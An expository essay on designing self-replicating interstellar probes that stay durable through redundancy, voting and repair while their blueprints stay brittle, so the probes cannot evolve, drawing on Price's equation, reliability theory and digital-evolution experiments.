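# Robust Machines with Brittle Blueprints: Can Self-Replicating Probes Be Durable Without Being Able to Evolve?

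## The fragility objection and the proposed division

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that can build working copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed that a machine can in principle build a copy of itself. Nobody has built one, and Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, puts the task well beyond present abilities. Most discussion of these probes comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. They could reach every star in the galaxy in much less time than the galaxy has existed, so their apparent absence from our solar system needs explaining. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, still considers them a rational way to investigate the galaxy, whether for knowledge or defence. Much of the thinking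 about how to keep replicators from evolving comes from work on nanodevices, hypothetical machines of molecular size, some of which would also copy themselves.

### One reproduction cycle

The cycle begins when a probe reaches a star and picks a place to land. Kowald suggests a large asteroid or a small moon, where gravity is weak, there is no atmosphere to interfere, and there is enough of the right material. There the probe mines and refines material and builds the intermediate machinery it needs to make something as complicated as a spacecraft. It then builds one or more offspring, copies the blueprint, the stored description of how to make a probe, into each, and launches them towards other stars.

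In Kowald's worked example, the stars are 5 light years apart and the probe travels at 1% of the speed of light, so each crossing takes 500 years. Building takes another 500 years, so a generation lasts about 1,000 years. A line of probes travelling straight across a galactic disc 100,000 light years wide would go through about 20,000 generations in 20 million years. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) cites earlier estimates of 4 million to 300 million years for filling the galaxy, a range that includes this figure. It also puts the total number of replications at about 100 billion, roughly one per star. Designers therefore have to allow for very long lines of descent and a great many chances of a mistake.

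Suppose a probe's arm snaps while the probe is loading ore. This is wear damage, a fault that arises in one machine during its life. The probe may repair the arm, finish the job with another arm, or fail. If it still reproduces, its offspring get sound arms, because the blueprint still describes a sound arm.

Now suppose the arm is fine, but radiation changes one line of the blueprint so that the width of the elbow pin goes from 40 millimetres to 4. This is a blueprint error, a difference between a stored or copied blueprint and the original. The parent's own arm is still as strong because it was built before the change. Every offspring gets a thin pin and a copy of the altered line. If the offspring can still reproduce, the thin pin becomes a heritable change, which descendants receive and pass on. Kowald draws a parallel with living cells, where DNA holds the plans and other molecules do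 the work.

The two faults can overlap. A worn-out memory chip is wear damage, but it also causes a blueprint error if the stored text changes. A badly made arm might also go on making badly made arms from a good blueprint, a possibility that Freitas and Merkle (2004) take seriously in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. But the snapped elbow and the altered line are the ordinary cases. Designers want the probe to survive a snapped elbow, though many of them would like an altered line to be fatal.

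### Why stop a probe from evolving?

In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that a prudent civilisation would never build self-replicating probes. According to Wiley's summary, they argued that a mutation might lead the probes to wipe out the world that made them, or to break through any limit on their numbers and turn the galaxy's matter into more probes. Chyba and Hand, also according to Wiley, worried instead that mutants would stop exploring and prey on the probes that still explored. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) applies the equations that ecologists use for predators and prey, and assumes that mutation would keep producing new predators.

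A lineage of evolving probes could also lose its mission gradually, without attacking anyone. Selection favours the probes that leave the most offspring, and a probe that spends fifty years surveying a planet has fifty fewer years to build copies of itself. For nanodevices, Freitas and Merkle reach the general conclusion that evolvability is undesirable and that designers should actively avoid it, because evolving hardware would probably gain abilities faster than hardware designed by people.

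Wiley finds the cancer scenario overblown. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of replications in a galactic mission, and many people never have a malignancy. He concludes that the risk for the whole galaxy should be about one hundred-thousandth of the risk for one person, even before engineers improve on biology. This estimate holds only if one probe replication is about as likely to go wrong as one cell division, and nothing supports that assumption. The probe's blueprint may be far longer or far shorter than a genome, and it is exposed to radiation for centuries between copies. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) similarly argues that because evolution has found defences against harmful mutations, careful designers should manage at least as well. That may be true,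 but it doesn't establish what they should build.

### What evolution requires

How fast a population changes under selection is a matter of arithmetic. Price's equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, gives the change in the average value of a characteristic from one generation to the next. In words, that change equals the covariance between the characteristic and relative fitness. In symbols:

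Δz = Cov(v, z)

Here z is the value of the characteristic in each parent, v is the parent's number of offspring divided by the population average, and Δz is the change in the average of z. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, and it falls to zero if either stops varying. This simple form assumes that offspring resemble their parents. If they do not, the equation needs a second term, the average of v × d, where d is the difference in z between a parent and its offspring.

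For example, let z be 1 for probes that carry an altered line in the blueprint and 0 for the others. Suppose 1% of probes carry the line and it lets them leave 3% more offspring. The covariance is then about 0.0003, so carriers make up 1.03% of the next generation. This increase is small, but it compounds over generations.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, used the equation against the common belief that competition between things that copy themselves is enough to produce evolution. Companies compete, spin off new companies and go bankrupt, he observed, yet a spin-off resembles its parent so loosely that any selection blurs away within a few generations. His list of what it takes to build up complex adaptations is longer than the usual one:

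- there are entities that replicate;
- they differ substantially in their characteristics;
- they differ substantially in how much they reproduce;
- the characteristics stay correlated with reproduction;
- offspring inherit the characteristics with high fidelity over many generations;
- new individuals frequently make up a significant part of the breeding population;
- all of this continues through many rounds.

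Yudkowsky doubted that the last two conditions would hold for nanodevices on a single planet. The devices would use up everything within reach after a few generations, and then hardly any new ones would appear.

An interstellar probe gets no such help. At the edge of the expansion there is always another star, and the breeding population there is always newly built. In Yudkowsky's own biological example, a gene with a 3% advantage spreads through a population in 768 generations. Probes scattered over light years do not mix the way animals do, so the figure is only a guide to scale, but it suggests that 20,000 generations leave room for many such changes one after another. Designers who want to rule out evolution in probes have to remove the variation or the inheritance.

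In the comments below *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom granted that the essay's conditions may be necessary for complex structures but pointed out that harm does not require them. He imagined nanobots that replicate until a separate circuit shuts replication off. A mutation in one of them leaves its offspring without a working circuit, and those offspring multiply without limit, even if nothing further evolves. He added that selection could also work on variants present from the start, so that a type of space coloniser that was very rare at first ends up dominating the frontier.

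This seems right, and it is a problem for any scheme that only slows evolution. Yudkowsky's conditions describe a long accumulation of changes, which a designer could interrupt at any point, but Bostrom's case requires only one inherited change. Even if only one copy in a billion lost its limit on replication and could still reproduce, 100 billion replications would produce about a hundred such copies. Any safeguard therefore has to catch the first such change in the first machine that would pass it on.

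### Every change fatal

Some writers have therefore proposed that any change to the blueprint should end reproduction. Frank Tipler, the physicist whose case for self-replicating probes Sagan and Newman were attacking, had already suggested something similar. According to Wiley, Tipler suggested that designers could build in restrictions so deep that a mutated probe would be stillborn. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, included a version of the idea in the guidelines it drew up in 1999 and 2000. Freitas and Merkle quote the guidelines as recommending that a device carrying its own description encrypt it so that any replication error "will randomize its blueprint". *Creepy crawlies* (2006), a blog post on runaway replicators, recommends making sure that every mutation is fatal.

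A blueprint with this property is brittle, meaning that if any part of it changes, it yields no offspring that can reproduce. If a share p of the population carries changed blueprints and none of the carriers leaves offspring, the covariance term in Price's equation is exactly −p, and the next generation contains no carriers except those with new errors of their own. This holds whether the change was harmful, neutral or an improvement. In the terms that Freitas and Merkle take from the evolutionary literature, replicators without inherited variation are units of selection but never units of evolution, because some do better than others but the population does not evolve as a result.

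All this holds as long as the safeguard works. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* compares the self-destruction of mutant probes to apoptosis, in which a cell with irreparable DNA kills itself. It also notes that apoptosis sometimes fails, which can lead to cancer.

### Four objections under one name

The natural objection is that a machine that cannot tolerate one wrong character in its blueprint will not last long in interstellar space. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay called an encrypted genome a substantial competitive handicap, because its owner must keep decrypting it and cannot adapt to pathogens or to changes in its surroundings. He expected these drawbacks to eventually persuade people to build replicators that do evolve. Someone else replied that fragile replicators would at least avoid the arms race in which living things spend most of their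 resources on not being killed.

"Too fragile to work" covers at least four claims, and a reader could accept any one of them and reject the rest:

- (a) ordinary damage will disable the machine;
- (b) too few copies will be good enough to keep the lineage going;
- (c) the lineage cannot adapt to what its designers did not foresee;
- (d) tougher replicators that can evolve will displace it.

Claim (a) is about one machine during its lifetime. A probe spends centuries in flight and centuries more digging and smelting, so parts will fail. Anyone who pictures the probe as a car that stops when one wire comes loose will find (a) obvious, and will probably have only a vague idea of the other three claims.

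Claim (b) concerns how many offspring go on to reproduce. A lineage lasts only if each probe leaves, on average, at least one such offspring, and a rule that rejects every imperfect blueprint lowers that average by discarding copies. In Kowald's illustration of a failing lineage, each generation loses 5% of the previous generation's function, and the expansion halts after about 45 generations, 225 light years from home. That decline comes from imprecise manufacture while the blueprint stays intact, so a brittle blueprint would add further losses. Kowald does not claim that the decline is unavoidable, but he thinks that designers with short lives and finite budgets would have no reason to pay for the precision that avoids it.

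Perfect machines and perfect copying would settle (a) and (b) but not (c). Over 20 million years, probes will meet conditions that nobody planned for, and the brittle blueprint rejects beneficial copying errors along with lethal ones. The loss could be large, since *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* raises the prospect of mutation and selection leading over the generations to "vastly improved probes of many different species". The evolution that could improve the probes is also the danger the designers set out to avoid.

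Claim (d) depends on there being a rival, which could come from another civilisation, a careless designer at home, or a probe whose safeguard failed. The commenter's version requires only that customers prefer the sturdier product. Wiley doubts that rivals that hunt probes could do much harm, because probes can meet only inside solar systems and the explorers spread outwards at full speed. A predator has to stop and reproduce as they do, so it never catches the leading edge. This argument is stronger for the probes at the front than for those behind them, and it does not cover a rival that travels or builds faster.

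### Two tolerances

The proposed division separates two meanings of "fragile". The word can mean that the machine stops working when parts of it fail, as when an arm snaps, or that reproduction stops when the blueprint changes, as when a line is altered. A designer can write these two quantities down separately.

Let M(k) be the chance that a machine with k failed parts still completes its cycle, and let B(k) be the chance that a blueprint with k uncorrected errors yields an offspring that can reproduce. In the proposed design, M should fall as slowly as possible as k grows, so that a probe with ten or a hundred dead components can still mine, repair itself and build. This property is called fault tolerance. B should be close to 1 when k is zero and exactly 0 when k is one or more. Claim (a) relies on the assumption that M must drop as sharply as B, but the definitions don't require this.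 For example, a probe can carry three spare arms even if no variation is permitted in the line of the blueprint that describes the arm.

*Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* suggests that probes that need a great deal of self-repair might plausibly go one step further and replicate themselves. Conversely, a probe that can make every part of an offspring can, given material and time, make spare parts for itself from the same brittle blueprint it will later pass on. A probe can therefore be durable even if its blueprint is brittle, though this does not show that anyone could build one durable enough.

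The division is aimed at (a) and bears less directly on the rest. A probe that lives longer can make more attempts at a clean copy, which might help with (b) if each attempt uses few resources and the stored original stays readable. For (c), durability gives the probe more time with the old design but doesn't supply a new one. Whether toughness alone would hold off the rivals in (d) depends on what those rivals can do. The division answers even (a) only if designers can set M and B independently. They may not be able to, because a machine that keeps working with a bent part may also keep working with a part that the blueprint described wrongly.

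## Keeping the working machine alive: redundancy, voting and repair

The probe in Kowald's example has to work for about 1,000 years, half of them in flight and half on an asteroid. In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, Marinko (2026) points out that there is almost no evidence on how machines behave after about 50 years, and that the Voyager craft have lasted so long by using backup systems and having instruments switched off. The case for a durable probe therefore rests on arithmetic and on tests of much smaller systems.

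A designer has two ways to keep M(k), the chance that a machine with k failed parts completes its cycle, close to 1: installing more units than the job requires and repairing the ones that fail. Extra units help surprisingly little without repair.

### Three units and a vote

Suppose a navigation computer has a chance r of working throughout some period. The designer installs three identical computers, gives them the same inputs, and sends their outputs to a voter, a circuit that passes on the answer that at least two of them give. Engineers call this triple modular redundancy. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed it for space and military computers that nobody could service while they ran. The trio works if all three computers work, which has a chance of r³, or if exactly two do, which has a chance of 3r²(1 − r).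 Adding these gives

R = 3r² − 2r³

If r is 0.9, R is 0.972, so the chance of failure drops from 10% to 2.8%. If r is 0.99, it drops from 1% to 0.03%. But at r = 0.5 the trio is no more reliable than one computer, and at r = 0.4 it is less reliable, with R = 0.352, because at least two of the three have probably failed and the majority vote is then wrong.

This is a problem for long missions because r falls with time. If each unit fails at a constant average rate of once per century, r drops below 0.5 after 69 years. At the end of a 500-year crossing, a single unit has a 0.67% chance of still working, while a trio that relies on voting alone has a 0.014% chance, about one-fiftieth as high.

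Lyons and Vanderkulk's remedy was to vote more often, on smaller pieces. A single computer has a 37% chance of running for as long as its mean life, and three complete computers with a single vote have only a 31% chance. Dividing the computer into 60 modules, and tripling and voting on each, raises the chance to 95% if the voters are perfect. If the voting circuits are 99.9% reliable, reaching 95% takes 67 modules, and the chance peaks at 98.8% with 1,000 modules. Beyond that number, the extra voters cause more failures than they prevent. The computer is about six times its original size with 1,000 modules, but only 3.2 times with 67.

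### What repair adds

Amiri and Přenosil's *General Solutions for MTTF and Steady-State Availability of NMR Systems* derives the mean life of voting systems with and without repair. Let λ be the failure rate of each unit and μ the rate at which a repairer fixes a failed one. Without repair, a system of three units that vote by majority lasts 5/(6λ) on average, because it fails when the second unit does. If λ is one failure per century, the first unit fails after 33 years on average and the second 50 years later, so the system lasts 83 years, compared with 100 for a single unit.

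With repair, the mean life is

(5λ + μ)/(6λ²)

For λ = 0.01 per year and μ = 1 per year, this comes to 1.05/0.0006, or 1,750 years. When one unit fails, the repair takes a year on average, while the next failure is 50 years away on average. The repair therefore finishes first 50 times out of 51, restoring the trio to full strength. On average, the trio goes through about 51 of these episodes, some 34 years apart, before a second unit fails during a repair.

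Amiri and Přenosil's general formulas also cover larger groups. For the same two rates they give:

| Arrangement | Mean life |
|---|---|
| One unit, no repair | 100 years |
| Three units with voting, no repair | 83 years |
| Five units with voting, no repair | 78 years |
| Three units with voting, one repair a year | 1,750 years |
| Five units with voting, one repair a year | about 18,000 years |

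Going from three units to five shortens the mean life slightly without repair, but makes it ten times longer with repair. Keeping spares in storage works only a little better than having them vote. If two spare units did not age in storage, and a perfect switch brought each into service when needed, the three units would last 300 years in total.

When repairs are fast, the mean life is roughly μ/(6λ²). Doubling the speed of repair doubles the mean life, but making the units twice as durable quadruples it, so designers should value durable units even more than fast repairs.

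These formulas assume that units fail independently and at a constant rate, that the voter never fails, that every repair succeeds, and that the repairer never runs out of material. Even if all of that held, 1,750 years would be only an average, and a trio would have about a 56% chance of surviving a 1,000-year generation. A probe would also contain many trios, and if it needed a thousand, it would lose one about every two years. With units ten times as durable and monthly repairs, a trio's mean life rises to about 2 million years, and a probe with a thousand trios would run for about 2,000 years on average before losing one.

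The formula also treats the loss of two units as permanent failure, which is right for a computer that directs the repairs but too strict for a drill. If the repairer can still fix a drilling system after it has stopped completely, the relevant measure is the share of time the system works. Amiri and Přenosil's formula for that share gives 99.94% at one failure per century and one repair per year.

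### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Some faults end before anyone could repair them, as when a switch gives the wrong output once and then works normally. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956, von Neumann (1952) asked whether a machine could be reliable if all its components occasionally failed this way. He assumed that each component errs with probability ε at each operation, independently of the others. In a long chain of operations, the errors build up until the output is unrelated to the input.

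His first answer was to run three copies of a circuit and take a majority, using a majority component that also errs with probability ε. If each copy is wrong with probability η, the result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the trio formula applied to errors. As the machine repeats this step, the error settles not far above ε if ε is below 1/6. Components that err 8% of the time, for instance, give an error of about 10%. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error climbs towards one half, no better than a coin toss, however many copies the machine uses.

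The 1/6 figure applies to the most favourable wiring, in which all three inputs to the majority component should agree. For circuits in general, von Neumann's proof needed ε below 0.73%. His construction also tripled the number of components for every step in the calculation. A calculation of 160 steps would need 3¹⁶⁰ components, more than the electrons he thought the universe contained.

He therefore proposed multiplexing, which replaces each single wire with a bundle of many wires. A bundle counts as yes if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal, and as no if at most 7% do. After each operation, another set of components pushes the share of wires carrying a signal back towards all or none, so that small errors do not build up. This works for ε below 1.07%. With ε at 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions 2.7% of the time, and a bundle of 10,000 malfunctions fewer than two times in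 ten billion. He calculated that the builders of a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have to multiply everything 14,000 times for it to run for eight hours between errors. He called this impractical for the technology of his day.

Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that components with two inputs must err less than about 8.86% of the time for a circuit to compute reliably, and cites earlier work that established the 1/6 limit for three inputs. The two-input proof covers only circuits in which each component's output goes to one place, but Unger conjectured that the limit holds for all circuits. Reliability takes time as well as parts. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, reviews a proof by Evans and Schulman that a circuit of noisy components needs a longer chain of operations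 than a perfect circuit for the same task.

Von Neumann's result is useful for a probe because it means the parts only have to be reliable enough. He admitted, though, that assuming a constant and independent error rate was unrealistic, because real components differ and change with age and surroundings. He also noticed that a memory component that errs once will keep storing the error, so the machine may perpetuate its mistakes.

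### Rewriting damaged memory

Gács (1986) wrote that stored information decays, so the machine "must" actively maintain it. Researchers knew by the 1960s that this is possible even with poor hardware. *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968), a paper from Bell Labs, builds on a proof that memories can hold information reliably when all their components are unreliable.

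The usual method in spacecraft is scrubbing. Radiation flips a bit from 0 to 1 or back without destroying the memory cell. A scrubber reads through the memory at regular intervals, uses extra check bits to find flipped bits, and writes the correct values back. A simple code can correct one wrong bit in each block, so the scrubber has to return before radiation flips a second bit in the same block. The arithmetic resembles that of the trio, with scrubbing as the repair.

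Scrubbing matters most for field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose configuration memory determines their wiring. A flipped bit in that memory can change what the circuit does. Engineers often put three copies of a circuit on such a chip and scrub the configuration memory continuously, perhaps a hundred thousand times for each expected flip. According to the formula for independent failures, the resulting system should almost never fail.

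Tests have shown that tripling a circuit greatly reduces failures but does not eliminate them. In *Modeling Common Cause Failures in Systems with Triple Modular Redundancy and Repair*, Cannon, Keller and colleagues report ground experiments in which engineers deliberately corrupted the configuration memory one fault at a time. In the first experiment, 0.355% of faults made an unprotected circuit fail, against 0.0069% for a tripled one, a 51-fold improvement. Because there was never more than one fault present, the test was equivalent to infinitely fast repair. A perfect trio should therefore never have failed, but the tripled circuit failed 2,037 times in 29 million trials.

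### One cause, several failures

The trio failed because some single faults disabled two or three copies of the circuit at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, one energetic particle may flip several bits, or the copies may share wiring. Cannon and colleagues added such events to the repair model and found that if they happen at a fraction α of the rate at which a single unit fails, tripling and repair can extend the mean life by at most a factor of 1/α.

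Suppose the probe in our example has one common-cause failure for every hundred ordinary failures of a unit. The trio's mean life then has a ceiling of 100 times 100 years, or 10,000 years. With monthly repairs, the trio would last 20,000 years on average if all failures were independent, but with common-cause failures it lasts about 6,700. Past a certain point, designers gain more by separating the units than by repairing them faster. A second experiment that Cannon and colleagues describe supports this. Tripling a different circuit improved it 730-fold, and adding a technique to reduce shared faults raised the improvement to about 11,000-fold, with 3 failures in 2.4 million trials.

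Shared causes of failure can also be mistakes in software or design. The Space Shuttle carried five identical computers, according to *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), a blog article on self-repair in probes. Four ran together and voted, while the fifth ran independently developed backup software, so a mistake in the main program would not necessarily stop all five. A probe that builds its three units from one blueprint is more exposed, because all three would share any error in it and the vote may never reveal it.

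### Circuits that move around the damage

Rewriting cannot fix a burnt-out memory cell, so the machine has to stop using it and do the work elsewhere, as engineers on Earth arranged for Voyager 1. The Embryonics project in Switzerland built circuits that do this by themselves. *Self-Replicating Hardware for Reliability* (Tempesti, Mange and colleagues, 2007) describes a chip as a grid of small processors, or cells, each of which stores the complete program for the whole grid. The program, called the genome, has a section for each position. Each cell works out its column by adding one to the column number of its left neighbour, works out its row in the same way from the neighbour below, and runs the section for that position.

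Suppose a grid has two rows, three working columns and two spare columns on the right. A built-in test finds a fault in one cell of column 2. The chip switches off both cells in that column and passes signals straight through it. The cells to its right then recalculate their positions, so that the old column 3 replaces column 2 and the first spare replaces column 3. No cell needs a new program because each already stores the whole program. The project also designed a lower level of repair inside each cell, so that the chip can handle a small fault without switching off a column.

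Tempesti and colleagues tested the column repair in hardware, on the BioWall, though only with small applications. The test is still a working example of the division between machine and blueprint, because damage changes which cell does what but leaves the genome as it was. The chip can't make new silicon, so two spare columns cover only two faults, and a third is fatal unless the lower level can absorb it. To last for centuries, a probe has to manufacture replacements.

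### Who repairs the repairer?

That takes tools, and tools wear out. In the example with a mean life of 1,750 years, the repairer never failed. If instead a single robot arm does all the repairs, lasts 200 years on average and can't itself be repaired, the mean life of the trio falls to about 250 years. The arm usually fails first, and the units then fail with nothing to repair them.

*The Error Correction Recursion Problem* treats this as a possible infinite regress, in which every repairer needs another repairer. For mechanical tools, the regress can stop at two repairers. If a probe has two such arms, and each can repair the other in about a year, it will take about 20,000 years on average before both are out of action at once. This estimate relies on the usual assumptions. Independence is the weakest of them, because two arms doing the same work in the same dust will tend to wear in the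 same way.

Measuring instruments are harder to check, because a gauge can drift without any sign that it has. If a probe compares one worn gauge with another, the two may agree and both be wrong. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* points to a solution from metrology, the science of measurement. Since 2019, metrologists have defined all the base units by physical constants. The metre, for example, depends on the speed of light, and the second on the frequency of a transition in caesium atoms. A probe could therefore rebuild its standard of length from physics instead of inheriting a metal ruler, though it would still need a working laser and clock.

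### Parts that a probe cannot make

The supply of replacement parts looks like the most doubtful condition. Marinko, who spent his career in metallurgy and process engineering, thinks people who discuss self-replicating probes gloss over the hardest problem when they say a probe will mine local material and build a copy.

Marinko explains that refiners on Earth concentrate ore with the help of gravity, water and air, which an asteroid mostly lacks. Magnetic and electrostatic methods might replace them, but nobody has shown that they work on an industrial scale in microgravity, and they cope badly with fine, clinging dust. Smelting needs furnaces with heat-resistant linings, which must themselves be made in a furnace. A 1980 NASA study assumed that a self-replicating factory could make 90 to 96% of its own components and would receive the rest from home. Marinko objects that the missing few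 per cent are the hardest to make, such as semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and even the insulation on wires, which on Earth is nearly always a plastic derived from oil. The materials in the probe also age, including those in its repair systems. Metals creep and become brittle, thin layers diffuse into one another, and tin grows whiskers that can short a circuit.

Readers of Marinko's essay on the website Centauri Dreams answered some of this. Several pointed out that carbon is common in space. One put the organic content of some meteorites at 3 to 5%, and another noted that carbon and water are enough to make methane, which can be turned into plastics by ordinary chemistry. Glass could insulate wires, a rotating section could supply artificial gravity, and some asteroids already contain metallic iron and nickel. One reader had a friend who had researched furnace linings for use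 in space and thought the problem could be solved within a decade or two. Others supported Marinko with further examples, such as the capacitors and plastics that fail in 30-year-old home computers. Another recalled reading on a museum display that older chips, with their coarser wiring, withstand radiation better than newer ones, so a probe might do well to use primitive electronics.

These replies cover raw materials fairly well but barely address chips. The reader who was optimistic about furnaces called semiconductor manufacture by far the biggest hurdle. Marinko had asked for a flowsheet, a complete step-by-step plan for production starting from asteroid material. One reader saw no difficulty in drawing one up for iron, silicon and plastics, but did not supply it. Marinko accepts that physics does not forbid such a probe, and a flowsheet would be the right way to settle the matter.

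Until somebody produces one, durability depends on spares for any part the probe can't make. The repair rate μ for such a part falls to zero when the last spare is gone. Sending more spares doesn't solve this for a lineage, because offspring need the same parts. Wiley's galactic mission requires about 100 billion machines, but a probe that leaves home with 1,000 sets of chips can have at most 1,000 in its whole line of descent, even if none of them ever needs a replacement.

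### The direction of repair

Every kind of repair needs a standard to work towards. The scrubber uses its check bits, the Embryonics cell uses its genome, and a probe that makes its own spare parts uses the blueprint.

Suppose the blueprint gives the elbow pin a width of 40 millimetres, and two centuries of digging have worn its socket to 41. The probe can rebuild the socket to 40 or make a 41-millimetre pin for this one arm. Both repairs work, and making the pin is quicker. But if the repair program also saves the new width in the blueprint, every offspring will receive a pin that is too wide for its unworn socket. If the program changes the socket's width as well, the parts will fit and the offspring will pass both changes on. The repair will then have turned wear in one arm into a heritable change. To keep the blueprint separate from the machine's wear, repair must restore the machine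 to its blueprint without ever changing the blueprint to fit the machine.

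## Making the blueprint brittle: three methods and the check before construction

Radiation and copying mistakes can still alter the blueprint even if the repair program never writes to it. The designer wants a single uncorrected error to end reproduction, and can try three ways to achieve this: choose a machine that stops working after any small change to its blueprint, store the blueprint in an encoding where a small change garbles the whole thing, or have the probe check the blueprint before building anything and stop if it has changed.

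### Designs with no working neighbours

Eric Drexler, whose books started much of the discussion of nanomachines, thought that machines might be brittle even if nobody tried to make them so. In a preface to his paper *Biological and Nanomechanical Systems*, reproduced in Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*, he argues that anything able to evolve must regularly tolerate uncoordinated structural changes and stay competitive after each one. Living things meet this condition, but designed machines generally don't, because an engineer can change many parts together without having to run the half-changed versions.

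Suppose a wider elbow pin would make the probe's arm stronger, but would also need a wider socket, a bigger bearing and a new housing. An engineer would change all four drawings before building the arm, but a random blueprint error changes only the pin, and the arm can't be assembled. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's conclusion that building a self-replicating system from nanomachinery "does not entail building a system capable of evolution", which he thought would be a separate and challenging goal. They add that von Neumann made his replicator a universal constructor, able to survive some mutations, because he wanted it to evolve. A probe only has to build probes, so its designers can leave out much of that generality.

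The Foresight Institute published a short objection to Drexler's paper, on the grounds that evolution happens in the genome, not the body. A machine's ability to evolve would then depend on how many changes to its blueprint separate one workable design from another. The objection's example is a machine with quarter-inch pipes. If the blueprint lists every pipe, fitting, valve and support separately, a change to half-inch plumbing might take ten mutations. If the blueprint is highly compressed, one bit might set the pipe size, and the building process would adjust everything else to match.

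Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any given copy. Ten particular bits will flip together in only one copy in 10⁶⁰, so this would almost certainly never happen in the 100 billion replications of a galactic mission. But if a single bit sets the pipe size, it will flip in one copy in a million, and the mission would produce about 100,000 probes with half-inch plumbing. These probes might work perfectly well, so a change with a large effect is not necessarily lethal.

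Designers could respond by writing the blueprint out in full. Freitas and Merkle recommend a literal description of the parts over a recipe of building steps, because a change to a recipe can have almost any effect, from fine tuning to a redesign. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben also consider direct descriptions much more brittle than encodings that work like biological growth, and they raise the possibility of engineered replicators whose mutations always lead to dysfunction. The drawback is that a literal blueprint is longer, so it takes up more memory and gives radiation more to hit.

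A deeper problem with relying on the design is that a probe can fail at its job and still reproduce. Two comments under the Futurismic post bear on this. One reader said that some computer programs still largely work after he deletes random sections of their code. Another complained that people count an organism as working if it survives and reproduces, but a machine only if it does its job perfectly. The standard for organisms is the one that matters for a probe. Its designers would call a probe with no survey program broken, but it can still mine, smelt and build, and it will probably reproduce faster than the others. The same is true of a probe that has lost the circuit limiting its replication. Designers fear these changes most, and a design whose brittleness lies in its moving parts does not prevent them.

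Engineers would also struggle to confirm that a design has no working neighbours. In a passage quoted by Freitas and Merkle, Yudkowsky expected human designs to contain precise patterns that break easily, but he also asked whether anyone had audited the replicator against the mutations it was likely to suffer. A blueprint of a trillion bits, a round number chosen for illustration, has a trillion neighbours that differ by one bit and about 5 × 10²³ that differ by two. Engineers could simulate some of them, but they would have to trust the simulation to predict which damaged probes could still reproduce after 500 years on an asteroid.

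### A test on random programs

Very short replicators are easier to study. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) used Avida, a software system in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Each program is a sequence of instructions chosen from a set of 26. LaBar and colleagues generated a billion random programs at each of three lengths and kept those that could replicate and whose offspring could too. They found 6 with 8 instructions, 58 with 15 and 106 with 30, a total of 170 out of 3 billion.

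They wanted to know whether any of these sat on an isolated peak, where every possible mutation would stop it from replicating. This is the pure form of Drexler's brittleness. From each replicator they started ten populations of 3,600 programs and let them evolve for 1,000 generations, with an instruction changing in about one copy in ten. Fitness in this experiment meant replication speed, and most replicators more than doubled it. LaBar and colleagues called the roughly 3% that did not "evolutionary sterile".

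The label "sterile" covers more than isolated peaks. It would also apply to a program that became 80% faster, or to one that was already too fast to have much room to improve, and in both cases many mutants could still have replicated. A program on a true isolated peak would normally show no gain and so fall within the 3%, which makes that figure closer to an upper limit on the share of isolated peaks in this sample than to a measure of it. A computer could test for isolated peaks more directly by trying every one-instruction change to a program, since a program with 15 instructions has only 375 of them.

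Random programs may also be a poor guide to engineered ones, and Drexler's argument is about design. LaBar and colleagues included one engineered program in their experiment, the 15-instruction ancestor that a person had written for Avida. In longer trials that rewarded programs for evolving new logical functions, all 58 random replicators of the same length gained at least one function in at least one of their ten trials. The hand-written program did worst, gaining new functions in only one of its ten trials, though it gained two in that trial.

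This fits Drexler's expectation, but one trial in ten is well above zero. There may also be another explanation. LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, found that replicators that were better at speeding up their own copying were worse at gaining new functions, and vice versa. They had already suspected this trade-off in the hand-written ancestor. A replicator that looks almost incapable of evolving on one measure may do well on another, so designers who test only one measure could easily misjudge it.

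In the follow-up experiment, only 22 of 75 random fixed-length replicators copied themselves exactly when the mutation rate was zero. The other 53 made the same mistakes every time because of how their copying instructions worked. A probe with this kind of bug in its copying program would alter its blueprint even without radiation.

### Scrambling the stored text

The Foresight guidelines recommend encrypting the stored blueprint, so that the probe must decrypt it before building. In a suitable scheme, changing any one bit of the stored text changes about half the bits of the decrypted text, in no useful pattern. The result is a random text rather than a neighbour of the original blueprint, so it doesn't matter how many workable neighbours the original had.

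Ordinary encryption will not necessarily do this. Some ciphers combine the text with a stream of key bits, one bit at a time, so one flipped bit in the stored version flips one bit in the decrypted version. The 40-millimetre pin could still become a 4-millimetre pin. Other ciphers work on blocks of, say, 128 bits, and an error ruins one block, and sometimes a little of the next, but leaves the rest readable. If the ruined block described the camera, the probe would lose its camera and carry on reproducing. Designers would need a scheme in which every part of the decrypted text depends on every bit of the stored one.

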